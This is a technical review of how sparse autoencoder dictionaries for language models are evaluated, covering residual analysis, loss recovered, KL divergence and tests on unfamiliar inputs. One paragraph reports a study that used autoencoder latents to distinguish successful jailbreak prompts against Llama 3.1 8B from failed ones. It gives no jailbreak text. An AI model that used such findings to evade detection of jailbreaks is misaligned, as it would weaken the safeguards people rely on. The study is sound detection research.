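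The floor is also an extrapolation to sizes nobody has trained. When Gao and colleagues fitted error against training compute instead, they got a floor of 0.09, which the formula above does not reach at any realistic $k$. A very long tail of rare features could look like a floor over the range of sizes they tried.

### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residual directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. For each autoencoder, they fitted linear predictions on 150,000 activations and scored them on another 97,000.

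They first predicted the squared length of the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ from the activation, using a single direction $u$ and a constant:

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 \approx u^{\top} x + \text{constant}.$$

They report that a linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length, though it worked less well in the first and last few layers. The result is surprising because a squared length is not normally a linear function.

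Missing features would explain it. Suppose that all features are perpendicular, that feature $i$ is either off or fires with a fixed strength $s_i$, and that the dictionary reconstructs everything except a few missing features. Each coefficient $a_i$ is then either 0 or $s_i$, so $a_i^2 = s_i a_i$ and

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 = \sum_{\text{missing}} a_i^2 = \sum_{\text{missing}} s_i a_i = \Big( \sum_{\text{missing}} s_i f_i \Big)^{\!\top} x .$$

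The direction in brackets predicts the squared length exactly. If strengths vary or the features overlap slightly, the prediction becomes approximate.

However, the residual's length could also be predictable for reasons other than missing features. For example, a dictionary might reconstruct prose well but leave large random errors on computer code. If the model has a feature for code, a linear function of $x$ could predict long residuals on code even though the dictionary lacks no features. Engels and colleagues tried simpler predictors, including the identity of the token, the length of the activation and the model's loss. Outside the first few layers, these all did much worse than the full activation. This rules out some simple explanations, but not one like the code example.

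They next predicted the residual vector with a matrix, $r \approx Bx$. This explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, and less for wider dictionaries and those with a higher L0. If the missing features occupied a subspace perpendicular to all the other features, $B$ could project $x$ onto that subspace and predict the residual perfectly.

$B$ does more than correct for shrinkage. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so adding back a fraction of $x$ would reduce the error. If $B$ did only this, $Bx$ would point in nearly the same direction as $x$, but Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between them.

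### Splitting the error into three parts

The nonlinear error is the part of the residual that $Bx$ fails to predict. Engels and colleagues measure it as the fraction of variance still unexplained after adding $Bx$ to the reconstruction. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, this fraction stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes at fixed L0. In four other layers it fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, but few dictionaries were available for those layers, so the trend is uncertain.

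Engels and colleagues use this to divide the FVU of a dictionary with $N$ latents into three parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(N) = \underbrace{\mathrm{FVU}(N) - F_\infty}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{F_\infty - F_{\text{nonlinear}}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{F_{\text{nonlinear}}}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

$F_\infty$ is the floor found by extrapolating FVU to an infinitely wide dictionary. For example, if FVU is 0.30, the floor is 0.20 and the nonlinear error is 0.15, then absent features account for the 0.10 above the floor, and linear error accounts for the remaining 0.05.

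Only $\mathrm{FVU}(N)$ and the nonlinear error are measurements. The floor comes from a fitted curve, and dividing the unexplained variance beyond the tested sizes requires assuming that the nonlinear error stays constant. Calling the first part "absent features" also assumes that a wider dictionary lowers its error by learning new features. It might instead split a feature that the smaller dictionary already had, or use one latent for a combination of features.

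Even if the label is correct, a 0.10 share of variance indicates little about the number of absent features, because a rare feature contributes very little variance.

### Where the nonlinear error comes from

To interpret the parts, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or some structure that no small set of directions can describe. The residual is then

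$$r = \sum_{\text{missing}} a_j f_j + \text{dense component} + \sum_{\text{captured}} (a_j f_j - z_j d_j) .$$

The last sum is the error from features that the autoencoder has latents for but whose directions or strengths it gets slightly wrong. Engels and colleagues hypothesise that most of the nonlinear error comes from this sum. If so, that part of the residual could be large even if the dictionary were missing no features.

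They tested the idea on artificial activations whose features they knew. They started with reconstructions from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, so the true features were its decoder directions. They then removed some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added for it, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with its noise.

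The method failed on activations that Engels and colleagues built from 100,000 random directions. The apparent nonlinear error varied with the number of missing features, even when they added no noise. The split is therefore reliable only if a model's features are arranged more like learned decoder directions than like random ones. Engels and colleagues cite other work in which random vectors were a poor substitute for real activations. But the features that matter here are the ones dictionaries have not found, and nobody can check how those are arranged.

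Their experiments on real residuals give modest support to the hypothesis. They trained one new autoencoder on the linear error of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary and another on its nonlinear error. The first reached an FVU of 0.54 and the second 0.59, and the second had slightly less interpretable latents. This is consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, but the difference is small. The second autoencoder still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so the result does not show that this error contains no unlearned features.

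Another result makes the source of the nonlinear error less clear. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of existing dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of latents on each token. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the encoder's poor latent selection were the main cause, a better search should have reduced this error. The decoder directions may be inaccurate, which no encoder can fix, or the nonlinear error may include some of the dense component.

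### Larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

The average FVU hides large differences between tokens. Engels and colleagues compared the errors of small and large dictionaries token by token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Multiplying the small dictionary's squared error by a single constant predicted the large dictionary's error well. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in size grew, but the large dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as the small ones.

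In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with dictionary size while the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same on each token. This suggests that a larger dictionary of the same design would not fix the worst reconstructions. A large dictionary is also of little help in working out what a small one lacks on a token that both reconstruct badly.

### When one direction carries most of the variance

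A low FVU can also be misleading. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Earlier research connects them to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. These values can put almost all the variance along one direction, the leading principal component. An autoencoder can then achieve a very low FVU by reconstructing that direction well, even if it does much worse on everything else.

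Delisle and Tan work out the size of this effect. Let the leading direction carry a share $w$ of the total variance, and split the residual into its component along that direction and the rest. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{lead}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} ,$$

where each FVU on the right compares the error in one part with the variance in the same part. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders reconstruct the leading direction almost perfectly, so less than 0.3% of the total error lies along it. Dropping the first term leaves

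$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w} .$$

They call $1/(1-w)$ the dominance factor. The error outside the leading direction is twice the reported figure when $w$ is 0.5 and 100 times the reported figure when $w$ is 0.99.

The most extreme case is Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, where $w$ is 0.9989 and the dominance factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for it explain 99.96% of the variance but fail to explain 33% of the variance outside the leading direction. A reconstruction that kept only the average activation and the leading direction would explain 99.89%, so the 14,336 latents of a full dictionary improve the score by only 0.07 percentage points.

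The table gives results for TopK autoencoders at the middle layers of five models. The last column shows the error when the leading direction was removed before training.

| Model | Variance in leading direction | Explained variance | Unexplained outside leading direction | Same, direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
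| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen dictionaries have the highest explained variance of the five and the largest error outside the leading direction.

The model uses the leading direction, so reconstructing it should count in a dictionary's favor. But a token's position along that direction is a single number, and giving that number 99.9% of the weight leaves almost none for thousands of other features.

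### Removing the leading direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract each activation's component along the leading direction, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in other directions by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in every other model they tested.

Part of the gain comes from latents that are no longer needed to reconstruct the leading direction. On tokens with massive activations, the standard dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the leading direction, which left almost none for anything else.

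The remedy had a much larger effect on which latents appeared important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then checked whether the top 50 had matches in dictionaries trained from other random starts. In the models where the top latents had been less reproducible than the rest, the remedy raised the share with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Most of the highest-ranked latents in the standard dictionaries were arbitrary pieces of the leading direction, and they had large effects because removing one disturbed its cancellation with the others.

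Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match even after the change, so a dictionary from one training run still contains many directions that are missing from another run's dictionary.

### Where the leading direction matters less

The effect is much weaker in some settings. The dominance factor is between 3 and 5 for the two Gemma models. In Pythia-1.4B, the leading direction carries 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer, where the factor is about 1.1. The effect also depends on which tokens are included. When the first token of each text is excluded, the leading share falls from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but is still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

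Many published dictionaries largely avoid the problem. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the leading direction is typically 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU. Rescaling every activation to the same length helps. For one GPT-2 dictionary, it reduced the ratio of the two errors from 10.9 to 1.03.

A dominant direction is therefore unlikely to explain the results of Engels and colleagues, who used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Gao and colleagues rescaled their GPT-4 activations in the same way, so massive activations probably did not distort their floor much either.

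### Traces of fine-tuning documents in the residual

Variance does not measure how useful the information in a residual is. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether a model's activations reveal that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. Attempts to determine this are called membership-inference attacks. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its residual and trained a separate detector on each part.

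In experiments with Pythia models, detection was weaker on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. Detectors also did better on the residual than on the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and autoencoder, across six architecture families. Text length, vector size and the words in each document did not explain the pattern. A privacy method that edits only latents could therefore leave the evidence in the residual.

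A simple calculation shows how a small residual can contain such strong evidence. Suppose that fine-tuning documents shift activations by $+s$ along some direction and other documents shift them by $-s$, while everything else varies along that direction with standard deviation $\tau$. If the two groups are equally common and the variation is roughly normal, a detector that checks the sign is right with probability

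$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $s = 3\tau$ this is 99.9%. The shift contributes only $s^2/V$ to the variance, where $V$ is the total, and that share could be one part in 10,000 or less. Accuracy depends on the noise along one direction, whereas FVU depends on the variance along all of them.

Not every detector finds this kind of evidence in activations. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports that a simple linear detector showed no clear improvement after a model was fine-tuned on mathematical text. The researchers suggest that such detectors may be insensitive with a sample as small as theirs. They also first reduced the activations to 30 principal components, which would discard evidence in low-variance directions. Their test used whole activations from a different setup, so it does not contradict the residual result.

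The detectors show that the reconstruction loses information, but they don't show that the dictionary lacks a feature. A detector can combine tiny differences from many directions, and the model may never use that combination. Some of what a detector picks up could also come from features that already have latents, if those latents activate slightly too strongly or too weakly.

### What can be inferred from the size of the residual

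A dictionary can leave a large residual even when it isn't missing any features. A complete dictionary, with an accurate latent for every feature the model can activate, has an FVU of 0.20 if 20% of the variance is dense noise. It can have the same FVU without noise if 50 perpendicular features of equal strength are active on each token but the autoencoder is limited to 40 latents. Since no features are missing in either case, training a larger dictionary to find more would be a mistake.

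A small residual also does not mean that every feature has a latent. The Qwen dictionaries are one counterexample. The orthonormal basis is another, since it has a residual of zero on every input but identifies no features.

Closer study of the residual can reveal some of the gaps. For example, training a second autoencoder on it may uncover features that the first one missed. But no analysis of residuals from the sampled text could find a feature that never occurs in that text, such as the one for "violet ledger at low tide".

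## Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The same amount of residual can be harmless or very damaging, depending on whether later layers use the information that the reconstruction lost. Researchers measure the damage by running the model on its own reconstructions:

1. They run the model normally on test text and record its loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat.
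2. They run the model again on the same text but replace every activation $x$ at the autoencoder's layer with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The later layers then finish the computation as usual.
3. They compare the two losses.

Delisle and Tan call the increase in loss the splice cost. A splice cost of 0.2 nats means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2.

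### Loss recovered and its baselines

To put the splice cost on a scale, researchers compare it with the damage from destroying the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} .$$

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), as in most of this research, $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces every activation with a vector of zeros. An autoencoder that always returned zeros would therefore score 0%, and one that reconstructed perfectly would score 100%.

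Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 after zero ablation and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.2}{12.0 - 2.0} = 98\% .$$

This baseline is very easy to beat. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, which is better than the baseline's 12.0 and would score 12%. A model that ignored the text and gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency might have a loss of 7.5, for a score of 45%.

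Mean ablation is a milder alternative that replaces every activation with the average activation, which is also the baseline for explained variance. If mean ablation raised the loss to 8.0, the score in the example would be 97%.

The score also depends on where the autoencoder is placed. Zeroing the whole residual stream removes all the information about the text that later layers would receive, whereas zeroing one layer's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. If zeroing the layer's output raised the loss only to 2.5, the same 0.2 increase from splicing in the reconstruction would give a score of 60%.

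### The same gap as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues point out that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score highly against zero ablation. Their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents scored 98.2%. They prefer to measure the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the dictionary's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

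Both figures describe the same dictionary. They look so different because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute. An increase from 2.0 to 2.2 then corresponds to

$$\left(\frac{2.2}{2.0}\right)^{-1/0.05} = 1.1^{-20} \approx 0.15 ,$$

or 15% of the original compute, even though the loss recovered is 98%.

The compute measure is easier to interpret but harder to calculate, because it requires a reliable estimate of how loss depends on compute within a model family. It also matches models only on average loss, so GPT-4 with reconstructions and a smaller model with the same loss could fail on quite different tokens.

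### How loss weights directions

Write $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ for the reconstruction error on one token. For small errors, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Squared error is just $\delta^{\top}\delta$, which counts every direction equally. Suppose the gradient term averages to zero and the curvature is 0.02 along one direction and 2 along another. An error of length 1 then costs 0.01 nats in the first direction and 1 nat in the second, although the squared error is the same. A feature that carries little variance can therefore matter a great deal to loss recovered if the model's predictions depend on it.

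*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, uses the gradient part of this argument to explain results on two small Pythia models. With eight active latents, the dictionary for the larger model explained 96.1% of the variance, but using its reconstructions raised the loss by 76.5%. The smaller model's dictionary explained only 80.7% but raised the loss by 66%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so its larger error was a smaller share of the total.

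Much of the loss increase came from training each autoencoder on only 10 million tokens. When the experimenter trained versions with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, the larger model's loss increase fell from 29% to 8%, slightly below the smaller model's 10%. The difference between the two models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size, but the first result still shows that a model can perform badly on reconstructions that explain 96% of the variance.

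Delisle and Tan's experiments support the same conclusion. When they removed the leading direction before training and restored it afterwards, the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction fell by up to 44% in models where that direction dominates. Explained variance in such models was often already above 99%, so it could barely reflect the improvement.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Raising the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely affected explained variance but generally reduced the loss added by splicing in the reconstruction. Replacing the outputs of attention layers with their reconstructions also tended to damage predictions more than replacing the residual stream did.

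Squared error is still informative for comparing similar dictionaries. When Gao and colleagues changed only the number of latents, they found a clean power-law relation between squared error and the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The relation could break down when they changed the number of active latents after training.

### Are reconstruction errors worse than random errors?

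If an autoencoder's errors were random, they would fall mostly in directions that have little effect on the model. In early 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 by replacing activations either with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. He measured the effect with KL divergence, which compares the model's whole next-token distribution $p$ with the new distribution $q$:

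$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

Loss uses only the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 and two others 0.49 and 0.01. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on that token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 1.9 nats. (Averaged over text in which each continuation occurs as often as the original model predicts, the splice cost and the KL divergence would be equal.)

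In the residual stream, reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Reconstructions are known to be too short, but that did not explain the larger change, because shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect. The result suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors in the directions the model depends on most.

Gurnee also suggested a more mundane explanation. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while the random errors were spread evenly over all directions. If a model used only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, half the squared length of a random error would fall in the unused dimensions and have no effect. The effect of a small error grows with its squared length, so this alone could make the reconstruction look twice as damaging as the random error.

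Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with more realistic errors of the same length. They took the direction of each error from the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They did not subtract the activation under test, as earlier experiments had, because doing so strongly disturbs the output by itself.

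They reproduced the gap when they compared reconstructions with evenly spread errors, but it mostly disappeared when they used the new, more realistic errors. At layer 6, reconstructions and realistic errors had nearly the same effect. The results varied considerably between layers, and the gap did not vanish everywhere, but they concluded that the errors were "no longer pathologically large".

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation gradually towards a target and recorded when the model's response rose sharply. The response was almost identical for real activations and their reconstructions, but the sharp rise came slightly later for reconstructions, which suggests that they lose some information.

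These results remove a reason to think that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are harmless or that the dictionary is complete. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features. An error whose effect is similar to that of such a difference could come from features missing from the dictionary, or from captured features with the wrong strengths.

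### Task benchmarks on reconstructed activations

Next-token loss can also make a reconstruction look better than task performance does. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested a model that processes both images and text on three sets of questions about images (MMMU, MMMU-Pro and AOKVQA). Replacing only the image-token activations with their reconstructions lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing the activations at every token lowered it almost to chance, and the model could not give a coherent response.

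The experiment does not isolate the cause, but errors may accumulate as the model writes. When loss is measured, the model receives the correct preceding text at each step, so a bad prediction does not affect the text it receives next. On a benchmark that requires a written answer, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If each token had a 2% chance of ruining the answer, only about 36% of 50-token answers would avoid being ruined.

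The result for image tokens is much more encouraging, and it measures a kind of behaviour that next-token loss on ordinary text would not. But benchmark accuracy is also an average, and a benchmark can only show that a feature is missing if its questions require that feature.

### Rare failures disappear in the average

If a dictionary lacks a feature and the omission raises the loss by $c$ nats on a share $p$ of tokens, the average loss rises by $pc$, just as a missing feature of strength $a$ adds $p\,a^2$ to the squared error. Loss recovered is an improvement because it measures a missing feature by its effect on predictions rather than its strength, but it still multiplies that effect by $p$.

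Consider a failure that costs 10 nats on one token in 10 million. On that token, the probability of the correct continuation falls by a factor of about 22,000, for instance from 90% to 0.004%. The average loss rises by

$$10^{-7} \times 10 = 10^{-6} \text{ nats},$$

and in the example with a zero-ablation gap of 10 nats, loss recovered falls by $10^{-7}$, or one part in 10 million. A score of 98% would become 97.99999%.

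Sampling error would hide such a change even if researchers reported every decimal place. If the splice cost varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, estimating its average to within a millionth of a nat would take about 250 billion independent tokens, six times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train their GPT-4 dictionary.

Listing the individual tokens on which the loss rises most would be far more efficient. A failure of 10 nats would probably appear near the top of the list if the test text triggered it, but otherwise it would affect neither the list nor the average. Many tests use too little text to trigger rare failures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures loss recovered on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, a sample with only about a 1.3% chance of including an event that occurs once in 10 million tokens. He et al. reserved a billion tokens for evaluation,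 enough for about 100 such events, but an average over all those tokens would still conceal the failure.

An experiment on training data suggests that the loss-recovered score also favours dictionaries fitted to common activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing a small training set. One picked activations at random, which preserves how often each kind occurs. The other repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen, which covers more unusual ones. Random selection gave better loss recovered, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe the latents from the diverse sample more accurately. This doesn't prove that the diverse sample revealed more rare features, since it also favoured activations with unusually large values. But judging the two methods by loss recovered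 alone would mean choosing random selection, which gives unusual activations less weight.

### What a perfect score would establish

A loss recovered of 100% would show that the average loss on the tested text had not changed. Individual predictions could still change, because the reconstruction might raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others. A KL divergence of zero on every token would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the reconstructions preserve all the model's next-token predictions on that text.

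Neither result would show that each feature has its own latent. The orthonormal basis described earlier scores perfectly on both measures but identifies no features. Trained dictionaries have a milder version of this problem. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared the smaller runs with the largest. After 5 million tokens, loss recovered was already close to its level at 500 million. But in one design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million, had a strict one-to-one match in the largest run's dictionary. Dictionaries with largely different latents can therefore preserve predictions about equally well. At most one of them could have exactly the right list of features, and loss recovered can't be used to tell which.

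Training directly for the score does not clearly solve the problem. End-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output distribution instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that the decoder directions of these autoencoders influenced GPT-2's output no more than those of ordinary autoencoders did, though they caution that comparing the designs at the same L0 may not be fair.

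Loss recovered may not fall even when a dictionary omits a feature that fires often in the sample. Suppose a model has a feature for banking that fires on every text about banks, but later layers use it only when the phrase "violet ledger at low tide" also appears. On test text without the phrase, a dictionary could omit the banking feature without affecting any prediction, so loss recovered and KL divergence would both remain perfect. Squared error would increase, because the feature is part of the activation whether or not later layers use it.

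## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Held-out text comes from the same distribution as the training text, so scoring a dictionary on it can't show how the dictionary handles a new kind of input. Researchers have tested this with images, misspelled text, new combinations of features and models with planted behaviours.

### From text to images

In the most encouraging result, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, but latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also fired on relevant images. The bridge latent also had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek Wikipedia articles about the bridge. This is weaker evidence than the images, because the training text may have included those languages. Templeton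 and colleagues chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how many others generalise this way.

An encoder receives only the activation $x$, whether the model is processing a picture or a sentence. A latent for the bridge can fire on a picture because the model represents the picture partly with the direction it uses for the words. With $S$ for the features that the sampled text activates and $F$ for all the model's features, the activation on an image is

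$$x = \sum_{j \in S} a_j f_j + \sum_{j \in F \setminus S} a_j f_j .$$

The bridge latent's response is evidence about the first sum but not about the second, which contains any features that only images activate. Suppose a picture activates ten perpendicular features with equal strength, one for the bridge and nine that no text activates. The bridge latent could fire as strongly as it does on text while the dictionary reconstructs only a tenth of the activation's squared length. The list of active latents would include the bridge latent but give no sign of the other nine features.

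### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, an ICML paper, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how autoencoder latents respond as inputs become less familiar. They trained a small GPT-2-style model (25 million parameters) on simple stories with almost no typos, and trained autoencoders on the same text. They then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitalisation. When every word in a story had a typo, nearly 30% more latents fired at least once during the story than on the clean version.

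The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested with an existing dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on chat logs. When 75% of the words in a set of exam questions had typos, about 10% more latents fired and the model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%.

They also combined the latents and the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \sum_j w_j z_j , \qquad w_j = \log(1-p_j) - \log p_j .$$

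Here $p_j$ is the share of training examples on which latent $j$ fires, and $s$ is the median squared error on the training text. Dividing the error by $s$ puts it on a common scale. Rarer latents have a larger weight $w_j$. With natural logarithms, a latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens has a weight of 6.9, and one that fires on half of all tokens has a weight of zero.

For the small model, the average score was 528 on clean stories, 558 on modern poetry, 569 on stories with typos in half the words, and 600 on Shakespeare. A classifier using only this score could rank a passage with typos in 20% of its words above a clean passage 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard statistical distance that requires no dictionary.

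The clearest warning came from the latents. Suresh and colleagues say that reconstruction error rose too, but they quantify it only as part of the energy score and give no explained variance for the unfamiliar text. The error term is about 1 for a typical training token because the formula divides by the median. If they calculated the score as written, almost all of the 528 comes from the latents. However, they intended the two terms to have similar scales, so they may have calculated it differently.

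Many current dictionaries are TopK autoencoders, whose L0 stays the same however strange the input is, so they could not produce the same warning. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues used only autoencoders with a sparsity penalty.

The meaning of the extra latents is also unclear. Suresh and colleagues call them spurious concepts that the model infers from the unusual input. The dictionary may instead be approximating a direction for which it has no latent, as in the earlier example of three vectors in a plane, where a fourth feature made two unrelated latents fire. Counting the active latents isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

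Neither model cleanly tests how a dictionary handles features absent from its training data. The small model's training data contained no typos, so the model is unlikely to have developed a feature for them. Llama probably does have such features, but its dictionary was trained on real conversations, which probably contain many typos.

An unseen feature might also leave the number of active latents unchanged. If the encoder directions in a dictionary the size of Korznikov and colleagues' were random unit vectors, even the closest would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with a new direction $v$. A feature of strength $a$ along $v$ would then add at most about $0.1a$ to the input of any latent, which may be too little to make another one fire. The squared error would still rise by about $a^2$, so the residual would be a better way to detect the feature in this case.

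Suresh and colleagues applied the same approach to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Of 9,938 such prompts, 4,571 succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers selected the 100 latents whose firing correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these fired at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of a failed one. Selecting the latents this way makes some difference expected, but the total number of active latents was also higher for successful prompts. A classifier based on the number of extra latents distinguished successful prompts from failed ones with 68% accuracy. The experiment compared jailbreaks only with each other, so it doesn't show that they activate more latents than ordinary prompts do.

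### New combinations of familiar features

An input can be unfamiliar even if the training text activated each of its features. Suppose three perpendicular features always have strength 1 when active, and the training text contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together. A dictionary with the directions

$$g = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2, \qquad f_3$$

reconstructs both pairs perfectly. A sparsity penalty even favours $g$, since one latent of strength 1.4 replaces two with a total strength of 2. But on a new input with features 1 and 3, the best available reconstruction is

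$$\hat{x} = f_3 + \tfrac12 (f_1 + f_2).$$

The reconstruction includes only half of feature 1, and it also includes half of feature 2, which is absent from the input. The squared error rises from zero to 0.5, although the input contains no unseen feature.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of shift on artificial activations with between 50 and 10,000 known features. In the training data, one feature appeared only with features from the first half of the feature list. The test data combined it with features from the second half. The task was to tell whether that feature's strength exceeded 0.5.

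One study compared autoencoders with an oracle that had the true feature directions. For each activation, the oracle used an iterative search called FISTA to find a sparse combination of those directions. On new combinations of features, the oracle was about 97% accurate at every size, while the autoencoders did much worse. The oracle's accuracy shows that the activations contained enough information to solve the task.

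To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the same search. They scored the results by matching latents to true features and averaging the correlations between their strengths, so that 1 means perfect recovery. The autoencoders scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing the encoder made little difference. A slower, classical method that learned its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95. They conclude that the dictionary limits recovery because its directions are wrong. Their appendix describes somewhat larger gains from replacing the encoder, especially on new combinations, so the encoder probably contributes as well.

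TopK was again an exception. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored 0.87 on new combinations. But in another experiment with 100 features, its score on familiar combinations levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45, so the good result may depend on training details.

The results for large numbers of features are harder to interpret because each feature had few training examples. With 5,000 features, even the classical method failed to learn the right directions, but the training set had only 5,000 activations with ten active features in each, so a typical feature occurred about ten times. Dictionaries for real models often train on thousands of tokens per latent. More data did not help the autoencoders at 100 features, but nobody tested whether it would help at 5,000.

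The autoencoders also recovered the features poorly on familiar combinations, so the unfamiliar ones mainly revealed existing errors. New combinations are therefore a useful test of sample completeness, since a dictionary with an accurate latent for each feature should handle them well. The researchers could not run this test on real text because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Their tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B instead used familiar kinds of text, on which the methods differed by only about one percentage point.

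### How the training text determines the latents

If a dictionary lacks latents for some subject, one solution is to train it on more text about that subject. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search system to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web collection. They then continued training an existing Gemma dictionary of 16,384 latents on the physics text alone.

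For comparison, they continued training the same dictionary on the whole collection. At the same L0, the specialised dictionary had latents associated with a much larger share of rare physics terms. In a separate test on short biographies, using specialised dictionaries instead of general ones to remove gender information raised a job classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group by 12.5%.

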